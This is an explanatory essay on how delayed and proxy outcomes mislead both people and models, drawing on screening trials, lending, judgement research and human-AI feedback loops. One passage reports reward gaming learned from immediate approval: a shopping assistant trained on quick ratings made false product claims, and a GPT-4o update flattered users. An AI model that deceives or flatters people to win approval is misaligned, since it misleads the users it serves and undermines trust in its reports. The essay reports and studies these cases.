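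The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find cancers. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. Researchers could report the number of cancers found at screening years before they could report the interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the interval cancers in January 2026.

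| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's main test, which was to rule out an increase of more than 20%.

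These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, and that about 82 interval cancers appeared later with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI therefore detected 76 more cancers, but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might have been left until the next screening without harm, or never have caused illness, and chance may explain part of the gap. Finding a harmless tumour raises sensitivity even if the woman gains nothing. But Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, so harmless early growths are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

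In the meantime, the radiologists could learn from the women they had recalled, about six with cancer and fifteen false alarms per 1,000 women in the AI group. They could not yet learn from the one or two cancers per 1,000 they had missed. A radiologist who adjusts only to the early feedback sees mostly false alarms and may become too reluctant to recall women.

Developers could retrain on the confirmed cancers, but if they labelled everyone else healthy, about a fifth of the cancers in the AI group would be mislabelled. Those are also the cancers that were hardest for the system and its readers to detect. Using archived mammograms from women with complete follow-up would avoid the error, but the images would be older. The product also had time to change. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the tested software as Transpara version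 1.7.0, so a hospital that buys a later version has to judge how far the result still applies.

### When an early stand-in misleads

Detection at screening is an early stand-in for the outcomes patients care about, and lenders use missed payments in the first three months similarly. A stand-in is useful if it predicts the final outcome and still does after the organisation changes its practices.

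The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 borrowers miss an early payment, and that 90 of those 200 default, as do 30 of the other 800. The lender then starts sending text reminders. These help people who forgot to pay but not people who are short of money, so only 100 in 1,000 borrowers now miss an early payment, but 120 still default. A forecast based on the two groups' earlier default rates predicts 79. To catch this, the lender has to compare the stand-in with final outcomes again after each such change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that changed conditions are most likely to go undetected before final outcomes are known, which is also when organisations depend on stand-ins most.

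Developers of language models often train on the user's approval of a reply, which arrives within seconds, as a stand-in for the later outcome. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on a shopping assistant that could see each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer during training. As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose but their real benefit fell. The assistant learned to make false claims, such as that televisions had a resolution they lacked.

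Liang and colleagues propose hindsight simulation instead. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering that the television lacks the required resolution. The evaluator gives a rating only after this simulation. An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The simulated result does not depend on the assistant's sales talk, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of assistant.

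| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase, up to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have found no reason to prefer the second assistant. However, the "later" outcome in this study came minutes after the purchase and concerned a single requirement. It takes much longer to find out whether health or career advice was good, and a simulator that gets those consequences wrong will train the assistant to give the wrong advice, even if the assistant cannot exploit the simulator.

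OpenAI had a similar problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later (dates from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

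*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) shows how training harder on a stand-in can stop it from predicting the next result in the chain. It follows 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation, trained partly with a reward model, which predicts the replies people will prefer. On users' conversations, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, the highest margin of the series, but active users' engagement fell by 2.9% in a randomised test. The developers have since treated win rates above 65% as a warning. Their engagement measure covers one week, so it too is an early stand-in and gives little evidence of whether the conversations did people any good.

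### What one bad result can teach

People can also learn almost nothing from outcomes that arrive promptly. A doctor with a true complication rate of 2% who treats 50 patients a year will see no complications in 36% of years. If her true rate is 4%, she will still see none in 13% of years.

| Complications in a year of 50 cases | True rate 2% | True rate 4% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 13% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
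| Two | 19% | 28% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% |

Suppose two doctors each handle about 50 cases a year, one with a complication rate of 2% and the other with a rate of 4%. Having exactly one complication in a year is only slightly more likely for the better doctor. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about ten years. Over those 500 cases, the better doctor would have 16 or more complications about 5% of the time, and the other doctor about 85% of the time. By then, their methods and patients will have changed.

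Doctors nevertheless respond to single cases. The health economist Manasvini Singh examined 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two American hospitals. UMass Amherst reports that a complication in a vaginal delivery made the doctor 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to switch to a caesarean for the next patient, depending on the statistical model. A complication in a caesarean made a switch to vaginal delivery 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely. The effects are small, but one patient's complication is not a medical reason to treat the next patient differently.

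Doctors can also react more strongly to some bad outcomes than to others. Warfarin prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but can cause serious bleeding. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, followed 530 Ontario physicians who had a patient bleed on the drug. In the next 90 days, the odds that they prescribed it to similar patients were 21% lower than before (95% interval, 0 to 38% lower). Prescribing did not change significantly after a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke. A bleed looks like the result of the prescription, but a stroke looks like the result of the disease, even if warfarin would have prevented it. Doctors who learn this way will gradually come to prescribe too rarely.

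People who review decisions make a related mistake, called outcome bias, when they judge the quality of a decision by its result. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described choices such as a doctor's decision to operate, along with the odds and the result. Participants rated the same decision as better when it turned out well. A manager reviewing the bakery loan could easily do the same. The officer's telephone call now looks like gullibility, and it would look like good judgement if the bakery had repaid, though she approved the loan on the same evidence either way. A lender's feedback reports to officers therefore have to group many decisions.

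### Two learners on different clocks

A model is much less prone to overreact. In 10,000 cases, a 2% complication rate means about 200 complications and a 4% rate means about 400, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the model also reacts slowly to real changes.

Suppose the lender retrains every year on the latest three years of completed one-year loans, and the true default rate jumps from 12% to 24%.

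| Time since the change | True risk | Risk learned at retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24% | 12% |
| 2 years | 24% | 16% |
| 3 years | 24% | 20% |
| 4 years | 24% | 24% |

After a year, every completed loan in the model's data still dates from before the change. A shorter window or a correction for maturity would make the model's predictions reflect the change sooner, but during the mortgage crisis even the corrected models of Yin and colleagues predicted rates that were too low. A loan officer may hear within weeks that local shops are closing, though this may reflect either a real change or just two unlucky borrowers.

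A decision can be wrong if the officer and the model both correct for the same error. In the first year, the officer notices that a score of 12% is too low and learns to add 12 points, which is exactly right. By the fourth year, the model gives the correct score of 24%. If she still adds 12 points, she gets 36% and refuses borrowers whose true risk is just inside the lender's limit of 25%. She can't learn of the mistake from their outcomes, because they never received the loans.

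The lender can reduce this risk by recording the dates of the loans each model version was trained on and showing them beside the score. It can then compare the officer's usual adjustment with the current version's errors, using only loans made since that version came into use and allowing for those still running. The adjustment she learned on an earlier version may correct for a period that the new version's training data already covers.

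## Giving outcomes back to people so that they improve

A loan officer who receives a fair summary of how her loans turned out may not predict better afterwards. In many experiments, people who learned the outcome of every case still did not get better at difficult predictions. Whether feedback helps depends on what is wrong with a person's judgement and whether the feedback reveals it.

### Where a judgement goes wrong

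Psychologists often study this with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. It uses two formulas based on the same cues, the facts a person uses to make a prediction. One formula describes how the cues relate to the true outcome, and the other describes how the person uses them.

Suppose the officer predicts how many days late, on average, each borrower will pay. She uses two cues, past late payments and a short trading history, which are unrelated to each other. Late payments deserve three times as much weight as a short history, but she weighs the two equally. Her achievement, which is the correlation between her predictions and the outcomes, is

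$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

Each symbol is a correlation, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Symbol | Meaning | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| $R_e$ (predictability) | How closely outcomes follow the best weighting of the cues | 0.8 |
| $G$ (matching) | How closely predictions from her weights agree with predictions from the best weights | 0.9 |
| $R_s$ (consistency) | How closely her actual predictions follow her own weights | 0.75 |
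| $C$ (outside knowledge) | How closely the parts of her predictions and of the outcomes that the cues don't explain agree | 0 |

With no outside knowledge, her achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54. The next table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Achievement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.54 |
| She learns the right weights | 0.60 |
| She learns something relevant by telephone ($C$ = 0.3) | 0.66 |
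| She applies her own weights with perfect consistency | 0.72 |

Her weights are badly wrong, but applying them the same way every day would help more than correcting them. If she did both, she would reach 0.80, the most these two cues allow. But she sometimes has a good reason to depart from her usual weights. When she hears about a broken oven and lowers her estimate, her consistency falls but her outside knowledge may rise.

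She can learn from a single late payer that her prediction was too low, but not whether the cause was her weights, a careless reading of the file or bad luck.

### What practice teaches

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens-model results from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The average participant resembled the officer, with an achievement of 0.55, matching of 0.81 and consistency of 0.80. A formula that applied each person's own weights with perfect consistency would have had an average achievement of 0.64. Matching was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but only 0.71 in tasks with more, which suggests that it would also be lower for people reading a full loan file.

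With about 100 trials of practice, people's achievement rose by 0.18 on average, from 0.41. Karelaia and Hogarth compared several kinds of feedback. Besides outcomes, some participants were told how they were using the cues. Others were given task information, meaning how the cues relate to the outcome, for example that late payments matter three times as much as a short trading history.

| Feedback | Tasks | Achievement at the start | Gain |
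|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Outcomes | 99 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Own use of the cues | 25 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Task information | 33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The raw gains are hard to compare because people who start lower have more room to improve, and some tasks combined several kinds of feedback. Karelaia and Hogarth therefore adjusted for the starting level, the number of cues and other features of each task. After this adjustment, neither outcomes nor information about people's own cue use predicted a larger gain. Task information predicted a larger gain only in the product of matching and consistency, which rose by an extra 0.08 to 0.12. Its effect on achievement itself was not statistically significant.

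This supports task information less strongly than the raw table suggests. The analysis compared different studies, and only ten tasks had no feedback at all. Still, matching and consistency are the parts of achievement that a person can control, so it is sensible to offer task information.

Practice also seemed to help more when the cues were related. In tasks with strongly related cues, the product of matching and consistency averaged 0.83 where people could learn and 0.46 where they could not. With unrelated cues, the averages were 0.73 and 0.72. Many of the cues in a loan file are related, since a business that is short of cash usually also pays its suppliers late. But each average for strongly related cues comes from only about a dozen tasks.

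### When outcomes are enough

Outcome feedback can help in simple tasks, such as those with two cues, but in more complex ones it has sometimes made people perform worse. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, discuss two explanations. The psychologist Berndt Brehmer thought that people lack the mental tools for learning uncertain relationships. Todd and Hammond had argued earlier that people can't tell from the outcome what to change.

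Niu and Harvey favour the second explanation, because people learn faster from outcomes when the cues are estimates from different advisers. If one adviser keeps estimating a 10% chance of default, another keeps estimating 30%, and about 30% of the borrowers default, the second adviser clearly deserves more trust. A model's score is also a cue of this kind, so an officer may learn from outcomes how much weight to give it, even if she never learns from them how to weigh late payments.

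Niu and Harvey's experiments also show what feedback on outcomes can correct. In the first, 87 people saw ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries and forecast the next year's figure. One group learned the true figure after each of the first ten forecasts, and nobody received feedback on the last ten. The table gives averages over all 20 forecasts.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
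|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of inflation (percentage points) | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Random error (percentage points) | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Total error (percentage points) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 24 | 33 |

The benefits continued after the feedback stopped, so people had learned something and were not just trying harder because someone was checking. But their forecasts also became more erratic, which cancelled out the gain in accuracy. Niu and Harvey suspect that people saw from the outcomes how much inflation jumps around and imitated the jumps in their forecasts.

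Feedback reduced overconfidence by about the same amount for easy and hard countries. People learned that they were generally too sure of themselves, and their calibration improved, but they got no better at telling good forecasts from bad ones.

A second experiment with 388 people varied how often feedback came. Feedback after every fifth forecast reduced the overestimate as much as feedback after every forecast. Summaries, such as a person's average overestimate over the last five countries, reduced it just as much and did not make forecasts detectably more erratic, but people who received them were about five points more overconfident than those who saw single outcomes. A lender probably loses little by reporting outcomes to its officers a few times a year, if it also shows them how far their confidence exceeds their accuracy.

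### Learning when to rely on a score

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI assistance did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination did better than either alone in tasks where people alone outperformed the AI.

Berger and colleagues suspected that participants had had too little chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, and none of the experiments took place in a real workplace. Few studies gave outcome feedback, and Berger and colleagues compared synergy with and without it. Synergy is how far the human and AI together outperform the better of the two alone, measured in standard deviations, so a negative figure means the combination did worse. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

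| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| With AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Without AI explanations | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) |

The clearest result is that explanations were associated with harm when people had no feedback. When the AI's predictions came with explanations, feedback was associated with a gain of 0.60 (0 to 0.94). An explanation may make a wrong prediction more convincing, and people can discover the error only by learning the outcome. But every interval for conditions with feedback includes zero, so the data do not establish that people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone, even with feedback.

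Other differences between the studies could also explain the gap, for example if researchers tend to give feedback in image tasks, where people can spot the AI's mistakes for themselves. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis, adjusting for each study characteristic that Vaccaro's team had recorded, and the pattern held, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. The comparison could also understate the benefit, since most studies average over the whole session, including the early cases, when people have had little feedback.

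Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, randomly assigned who received feedback on outcomes. In two experiments with 800 and 711 people, participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first made predictions for all the couples without help, then saw an AI prediction for each couple and could revise their answers. Some learned the true outcome after each revision. Some also saw a bar chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple.

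Feedback made people rely on the AI more, by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. It improved accuracy by about half as much in the first experiment, and by too little to distinguish from chance in the second. Across both experiments, the AI's predictions reduced people's errors by 14.6% when they had neither feedback nor a chart, by 18.5% with feedback alone, and by 22.1% with feedback and the general chart. Ahn and colleagues found no sign that feedback worked better with explanations, which weakens the case for the pattern Berger and colleagues reported. But the experiments used only ten scored couples and one style of chart, so other kinds of explanation might still work better.

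The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying on it more was usually a good idea. But after following it made one of their answers worse, participants relied on it less for the next couple of cases, and their errors grew. Doctors overreact to a single case in the same way after a complication.

An officer gains more if she learns which scores to trust, and people seem able to learn this when they see outcomes promptly. In the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's confidence, judged whether its answer was right and found out immediately. They learned to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one that was less accurate when it was more confident. Without feedback, people learn much less from experience. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave people AI recommendations but no outcomes, and found no overall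 learning over time. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students never learned the right answers, and their reliance on the chatbot did not change systematically from one conversation to the next.

### How much experience it takes

Even with perfect feedback, learning when to follow a model's score can take a long time. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, analyse a person who has her own confidence *h* that an event will happen, sees the model's score *b*, makes a yes-or-no decision and then learns the outcome. She has to find the best decision for every combination of *h* and *b*.

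Suppose the officer sorts applicants into four levels of risk, and the model's scores fall into ten bands. That makes 40 combinations, so 1,000 loans would provide an average of only 25 outcomes for each. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any learner's regret over *T* decisions grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\cdot|\mathcal{B}|\cdot T}$$

where |𝓗| is the number of her confidence levels and |𝓑| the number of score bands. Finer scores therefore give her more to learn.

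The task becomes easier if her confidence and the score are "aligned". This means that the event never becomes less likely when either of them rises and the other does not fall:

$$P(Y=1\mid h,b)\le P(Y=1\mid h',b')\quad\text{whenever } h\le h' \text{ and } b\le b'$$

She then needs only one cut-off for each of her own levels. For example, she might refuse applicants she considers safe only if the score is above 35%, and refuse those she considers risky if it is above 15%. She has four cut-offs to learn instead of 40 separate rules, and 1,000 loans provide an average of 250 outcomes for each. Regret can then grow as slowly as

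$$\sqrt{|\mathcal{H}|\cdot T\log T}$$

so the number of score bands no longer matters.

Alignment can fail when the officer has information that the model lacks. For example, high scores might mostly reflect late payments, whose causes she has checked by telephone, while middling scores reflect falling sales, which she hasn't checked. Among the applicants she considers safe, those with middling scores could then default more often than those with high scores. A single cut-off would lead her to refuse some of the safer applicants while accepting riskier ones.

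Corvelo Benz and colleagues ran learning algorithms on the recorded answers of more than 1,000 people in two earlier studies. Alignment was imperfect, but in seven of eight datasets an algorithm that assumed it still had less regret than one that did not. A person may not track outcomes as carefully as an algorithm. The theory also assumes that the person sees the outcome whatever she decides, but a loan officer never sees whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. A lender can make the officer's task easier by using a few broad score bands in its feedback. It can also check its decision log to see whether defaults rise with both the officer's own estimate and the score.

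### Feedback that people ignore

*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways accurate feedback can fail: a person's stated belief may not change, it may change too little, or it may change while the person continues to rely on the AI as before. The paper suggests testing both summaries of performance over many cases and prompts that make people reflect on the evidence.

An older series of experiments supports such prompts. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to predict from five facts whether survey respondents supported assisted dying. Participants could click to see the prediction of a statistical equation that was right 74% of the time on new cases. In the first experiment, students who had received outcome feedback on 120 cases were about as overconfident afterwards as students who had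 received none. They looked at the equation's prediction on 30% of the later cases, compared with 43% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the second experiment, some participants also saw charts comparing their confidence with their accuracy, including one for the cases where they had disagreed with the equation. The charts had no measurable effect. In the third, students had to enter from memory the average confidence shown on their chart, how often they had been right, and the direction and amount by which they should adjust, and a computer checked every answer. These students later opened the equation on 68% of cases, compared with 48% for a control group, and were right 68% of the time, compared with 64% for the control group.

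The exercise improved assisted decisions by making people more willing to accept help, but it did not make them better judges on their own. When Sieck and Arkes tried it on students who had no equation to consult, the students' confidence fell from 75% to 71% and their accuracy stayed about the same. A lender that also wants its officers to judge better unaided has to teach them something about the cues, which is a reason to include task information.

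### Writing a feedback report

The following procedure combines these findings, most of which come from students and online volunteers, not working loan officers.

1. Take every decision from a fixed period whose outcome is now final, and group the loans by how the officer's unaided estimate compared with the score.
2. For each group, show her unaided estimate, the score, her estimate after seeing the score, and the share of borrowers who defaulted.
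3. State which outcomes are missing and which ones the lender's own actions may have changed.
4. Add task information, and show beside it how she uses the same facts.
5. Ask her to work out the correction herself before she closes the report.

Here is an invented report for the officer who approved the bakery, dated 15 July 2026. It covers the 300 applications she decided between April 2024 and March 2025, all scored by version 4 of the model. She approved 200 for the full amount.

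| Your first estimate was | Loans | First estimate | Score | Estimate after seeing the score | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the score | 120 | 10% | 11% | 10% | 12 (10%) |
| More than 5 points below it | 60 | 9% | 21% | 15% | 11 (18%) |
| More than 5 points above it | 20 | 22% | 12% | 17% | 3 (15%) |

The report then lists what the table leaves out.

| Not in the table | Number | What we know |
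|---|---|---|
| Applications you refused | 80 | Nobody knows whether these businesses would have repaid |
| Loans you cut to half the amount | 20 | Two defaulted, but the smaller loans may have prevented other defaults |
| Decisions since April 2025 | 290 | Some of these loans are still running |

The last table contains the task information.

| Fact about the business | Extra default risk in the lender's records | Extra risk in your first estimates |
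|---|---|---|
| One more late payment in the past year | 6 points | 2 points |
| Less than two years of trading | 4 points | 9 points |

When your first estimate was well below the score, 18% of borrowers defaulted. You would have had to raise those estimates by about nine percentage points to match that share.

She can learn the most from the middle row of the first table. Her first estimates for those 60 loans implied about five defaults, the score implied about 13, and 11 occurred. If her first estimates had been right, there would have been only about a 2% chance of 11 or more defaults. She moved her estimates halfway towards the score and was still a little too optimistic. The bakery is one of the 11 defaults, but the report doesn't single it out. In the bottom row, her estimates implied about four defaults and the score implied about two. Three occurred, so that row can't show which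 was better.

The task information suggests a reason for her optimism. She gives late payments a third of the weight they deserve, perhaps because owners explain them persuasively. She is also too hard on young businesses. The lender finds these errors by comparing two formulas that use the same facts, one fitted to loan outcomes across the company and the other to her first estimates. These formulas are the two sides of the lens model. Her formula can include the applications she refused, because she recorded estimates for those too.

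In the company-wide figures, selective labels can make late payments look less risky than they are. The lender should therefore base the figures on loans it approved at random, or state that they apply only to applicants whom officers would approve anyway.

Showing officers the score where an outcome is missing would teach them to agree with the model, including where it is wrong. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which participants first learned to classify images of cells from the true answers and then received an AI's predictions as feedback instead. According to its title, the miscalibrated AI improved people's calibration. But the researchers had told participants that the AI was about 94% accurate on such images, and defaults are much harder to predict.

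## When the model and its users adopt each other's errors

The lender could write its officer's feedback report because it eventually learns which borrowers default. Many organisations rarely learn the true outcome. Suppose a clinic uses a model to find fractures on X-rays. A more detailed scan would settle whether a bone is broken, but few patients have one, and for the rest the clinic has only the doctor's diagnosis. It retrains the model on these diagnoses, which doctors made after seeing the previous model's answers. The doctors also learn from the model, because its answers are the only feedback they regularly get, so each can adopt the other's mistakes.

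### How assisted decisions become the next model

Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) set out a theory of this process in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*. In each round, a firm trains a model to reproduce the decisions that people made with the help of the previous model. People then use the new model, and their decisions become the next set of labels. The model's predictions can change these labels but not the truth, whereas in most work on performative prediction they change the outcomes. For example, a prediction may affect whether a doctor records a fracture, but not whether the bone is broken.

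Let *u* be the average quality of the model's answers. For the clinic, this could be the share of X-rays that the model classifies correctly. The "collaborative characteristic function" gives the average quality of the decisions people make with that model's help:

$$\Delta(u)=u+\delta(u)$$

Here δ is the difference people make. It is positive if they improve on the model's answers and negative if they make them worse. It can also differ between two equally good models, but the formula leaves this out for simplicity. The theory assumes that the firm copies the assisted decisions perfectly, so their quality in one round is the quality of the model in the next:

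$$u_{t+1}=\Delta(u_t)$$

Sühr and colleagues call the resulting sequence the collaborative learning path. It reaches a stable point where Δ(*u*) = *u*, meaning that the quality of assisted decisions stops changing.

They prove two propositions. If people never make a model's answers worse on average, whichever model they use, quality never falls from one round to the next and eventually stabilizes. If people never make the answers better, quality never rises and also stabilizes. The proofs rely on quality having an upper and a lower limit. The theory also ignores very small differences, so quality can rise or fall only a limited number of times before it stops changing. Neither proposition guarantees that the stable point is close to the truth.

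### Two clinics with the same growing agreement

Suppose assisted quality is 0.46 + 0.5*u* at clinic A and 0.30 + 0.5*u* at clinic B. Clinic A starts with a model that is right 70% of the time, and clinic B with one that is right 80% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that doctors at A change the model's answer only when it is wrong, and doctors at B only when it is right.

| Round | A: model | A: assisted | A: answers changed | B: model | B: assisted | B: answers changed |
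|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 81% | 11% | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 86.5% | 5.5% | 70% | 65% | 5% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 89.3% | 2.8% | 65% | 62.5% | 2.5% |
| In the long run | 92% | 92% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 0% |

The clinics' managers don't know which bones are broken, so they can't see the quality columns. They see only how often doctors change the model's answer, and that share halves every round at both clinics. By the end, the doctors and the model at B agree on every X-ray and are wrong about 40% of them, but B's managers could easily conclude that the model is improving and that doctors are right to trust it more.

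Clinic B would have ended up at 60% even with a better first model. A perfect model would have fallen to 80% after one round and 70% after two, and then continued down to 60%. A model that started at 50% would have risen to 60%. When the function is a straight line like these, the line alone determines the final quality.

With a curved function, the model's starting quality can determine where it ends up. Suppose better models always lead to better decisions, and doctors make the answers worse when the model's quality is between 60% and 75% but better when it is between 75% and 90%. A model that starts at 74% then falls to 60%, while one that starts at 76% rises to 90%. Sühr and colleagues point out that a firm without access to the truth cannot tell which of these stable points it has reached.

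### What people did with a knapsack

To estimate such a function, the researchers needed a task in which they knew the right answer and the participants did not. They chose the knapsack problem, in which a person picks the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. With 18 items, a computer can find the best set, but people find the task hard. Each participant had three minutes for each of ten problems. 1,408 people completed the study, and the analysis covers 1,289 of them. The quality of an answer is the value of the chosen items as a percentage of the best possible value.

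People who worked alone reached 90.9%. Others saw a solution from one of six models, whose average quality ranged from 72% to 92%. With the weakest model, people reached 89.4%, about 17.5 points better than the model's own solutions. With the strongest, they reached 92.6%, about half a point better than the model's own, a difference that could be due to chance. Sühr and colleagues therefore estimate that repeated retraining would settle at around 92%. If people's performance rises linearly with model quality between those two results, a model that started at 72% would reach 89% after one round of retraining and 92% after two. This would help a firm with a poor first model, but the end result is only slightly better than what people achieved alone.

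Participants could have done better. The screen showed the value of their own solution and of the model's, so anyone could have submitted the better of the two, but some people still submitted a solution that was worse than the model's. As the models improved, people followed them more often, but those who departed from a good model were also more likely to do worse than it.

Bonuses made no statistically significant difference to quality among participants without a model. Average quality was 89.7% with no bonus and between 88.6% and 90% with a bonus of 2, 10 or 20 pence for each percentage point above 70%. The researchers did not test whether bonuses make people use advice better, which is what an organisation in this position would most want to know.

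The experiment also never ran the loop. To keep costs down, the researchers trained all six models on perfect solutions instead of participants' answers, and treated the models as successive rounds. The estimate does not cover models below 72%, where people might behave differently. A real firm's model will also not copy its users perfectly. Quality settles at a lower level if the model picks up only part of their improvements, and at a higher level if it averages out their careless mistakes.

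A further simplification in the theory is that people respond to a given model the same way however long they have worked with it. This matters more for the clinic, because several experiments suggest that people's own judgement changes as they use a model.

### How a small bias grows

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments, with 1,401 participants, that followed a bias from people to an AI system and back. In the first, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their 5,000 judgements gave that answer 65% of the time.

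The model exaggerated the bias because the judgements were noisy. People were right only 63% of the time, and a model that cannot predict a label from the picture can still reduce its errors by giving the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot tested this by adding the same small bias to accurate labels and to random ones. The model trained on the accurate labels reproduced the bias without enlarging it. The model trained on the random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", answered "more sad" every time, which minimises errors on such labels.

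Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The model trained on people's judgements was right 66% of the time, slightly more often than the people, but its bias was five times as large as theirs.

Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the model's answer and could then change their own. Before they saw any of the model's answers, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with the model, their first answer was "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, a rise of 0.84 standard deviations, and 61.4% of the time in the last block.

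Glickman and Sharot tested whether people would have the same effect on each other by replacing the model with participants who had studied the first group's judgements. They also misled some people about whether their partner was human.

| Partner | What participants were told | First answers of "more sad", from first to last block | Changed their answer when the partner disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
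| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | Human | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
| Human | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| Human | Human | No significant change (average 51.5%) | 11% |

The human partners had not exaggerated the original bias, and people who knew they were working with humans did not become more biased. The AI's answers and the label "AI" each contributed to the effect. A clinic's doctors might therefore pick up a model's biases faster than a colleague's, even if the biases are the same.

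People may not notice this happening. In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots moved right, and worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one that overestimated by 25 points on average. The overestimating algorithm raised the bias in their own estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points (0.28 standard deviations). Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two algorithms' effects were equally large. Asking doctors whether the model has changed their judgement is therefore an unreliable way to find out.

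In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked a real image generator, Stable Diffusion, for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. After people looked at these images, they picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise.

In these experiments, nobody retrained a model on the judgements of the people it had biased, so we don't know how much the bias would have grown with further rounds. It is also unknown how long the bias lasts in people. A doctor with twenty years' experience of reading X-rays may be harder to sway than a volunteer who has half a second to look at twelve faces.

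### Learning the model instead of the task

People can also pick up a model's tendencies from advice that is mostly good. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), 1,096 online participants each assessed 50 defendants, estimating the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The only feedback participants received was the algorithm's estimates, and they never learned the actual outcomes.

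Everyone made a first estimate without help. One group then always saw the algorithm's estimate, as in Green and Chen's earlier experiment, and another never did. For a third group, a second program used the person's first estimate to determine whether the algorithm's was likely to be more accurate, and showed the algorithm's only in those cases, which were 37% of the total.

| | Never saw advice | Always saw advice | Saw advice when it was likely to help |
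|---|---|---|---|
| First estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's | 52.5% | 58.0% | 62.5% |
| Distance between people's first estimates and the algorithm's (0 means the same distribution) | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
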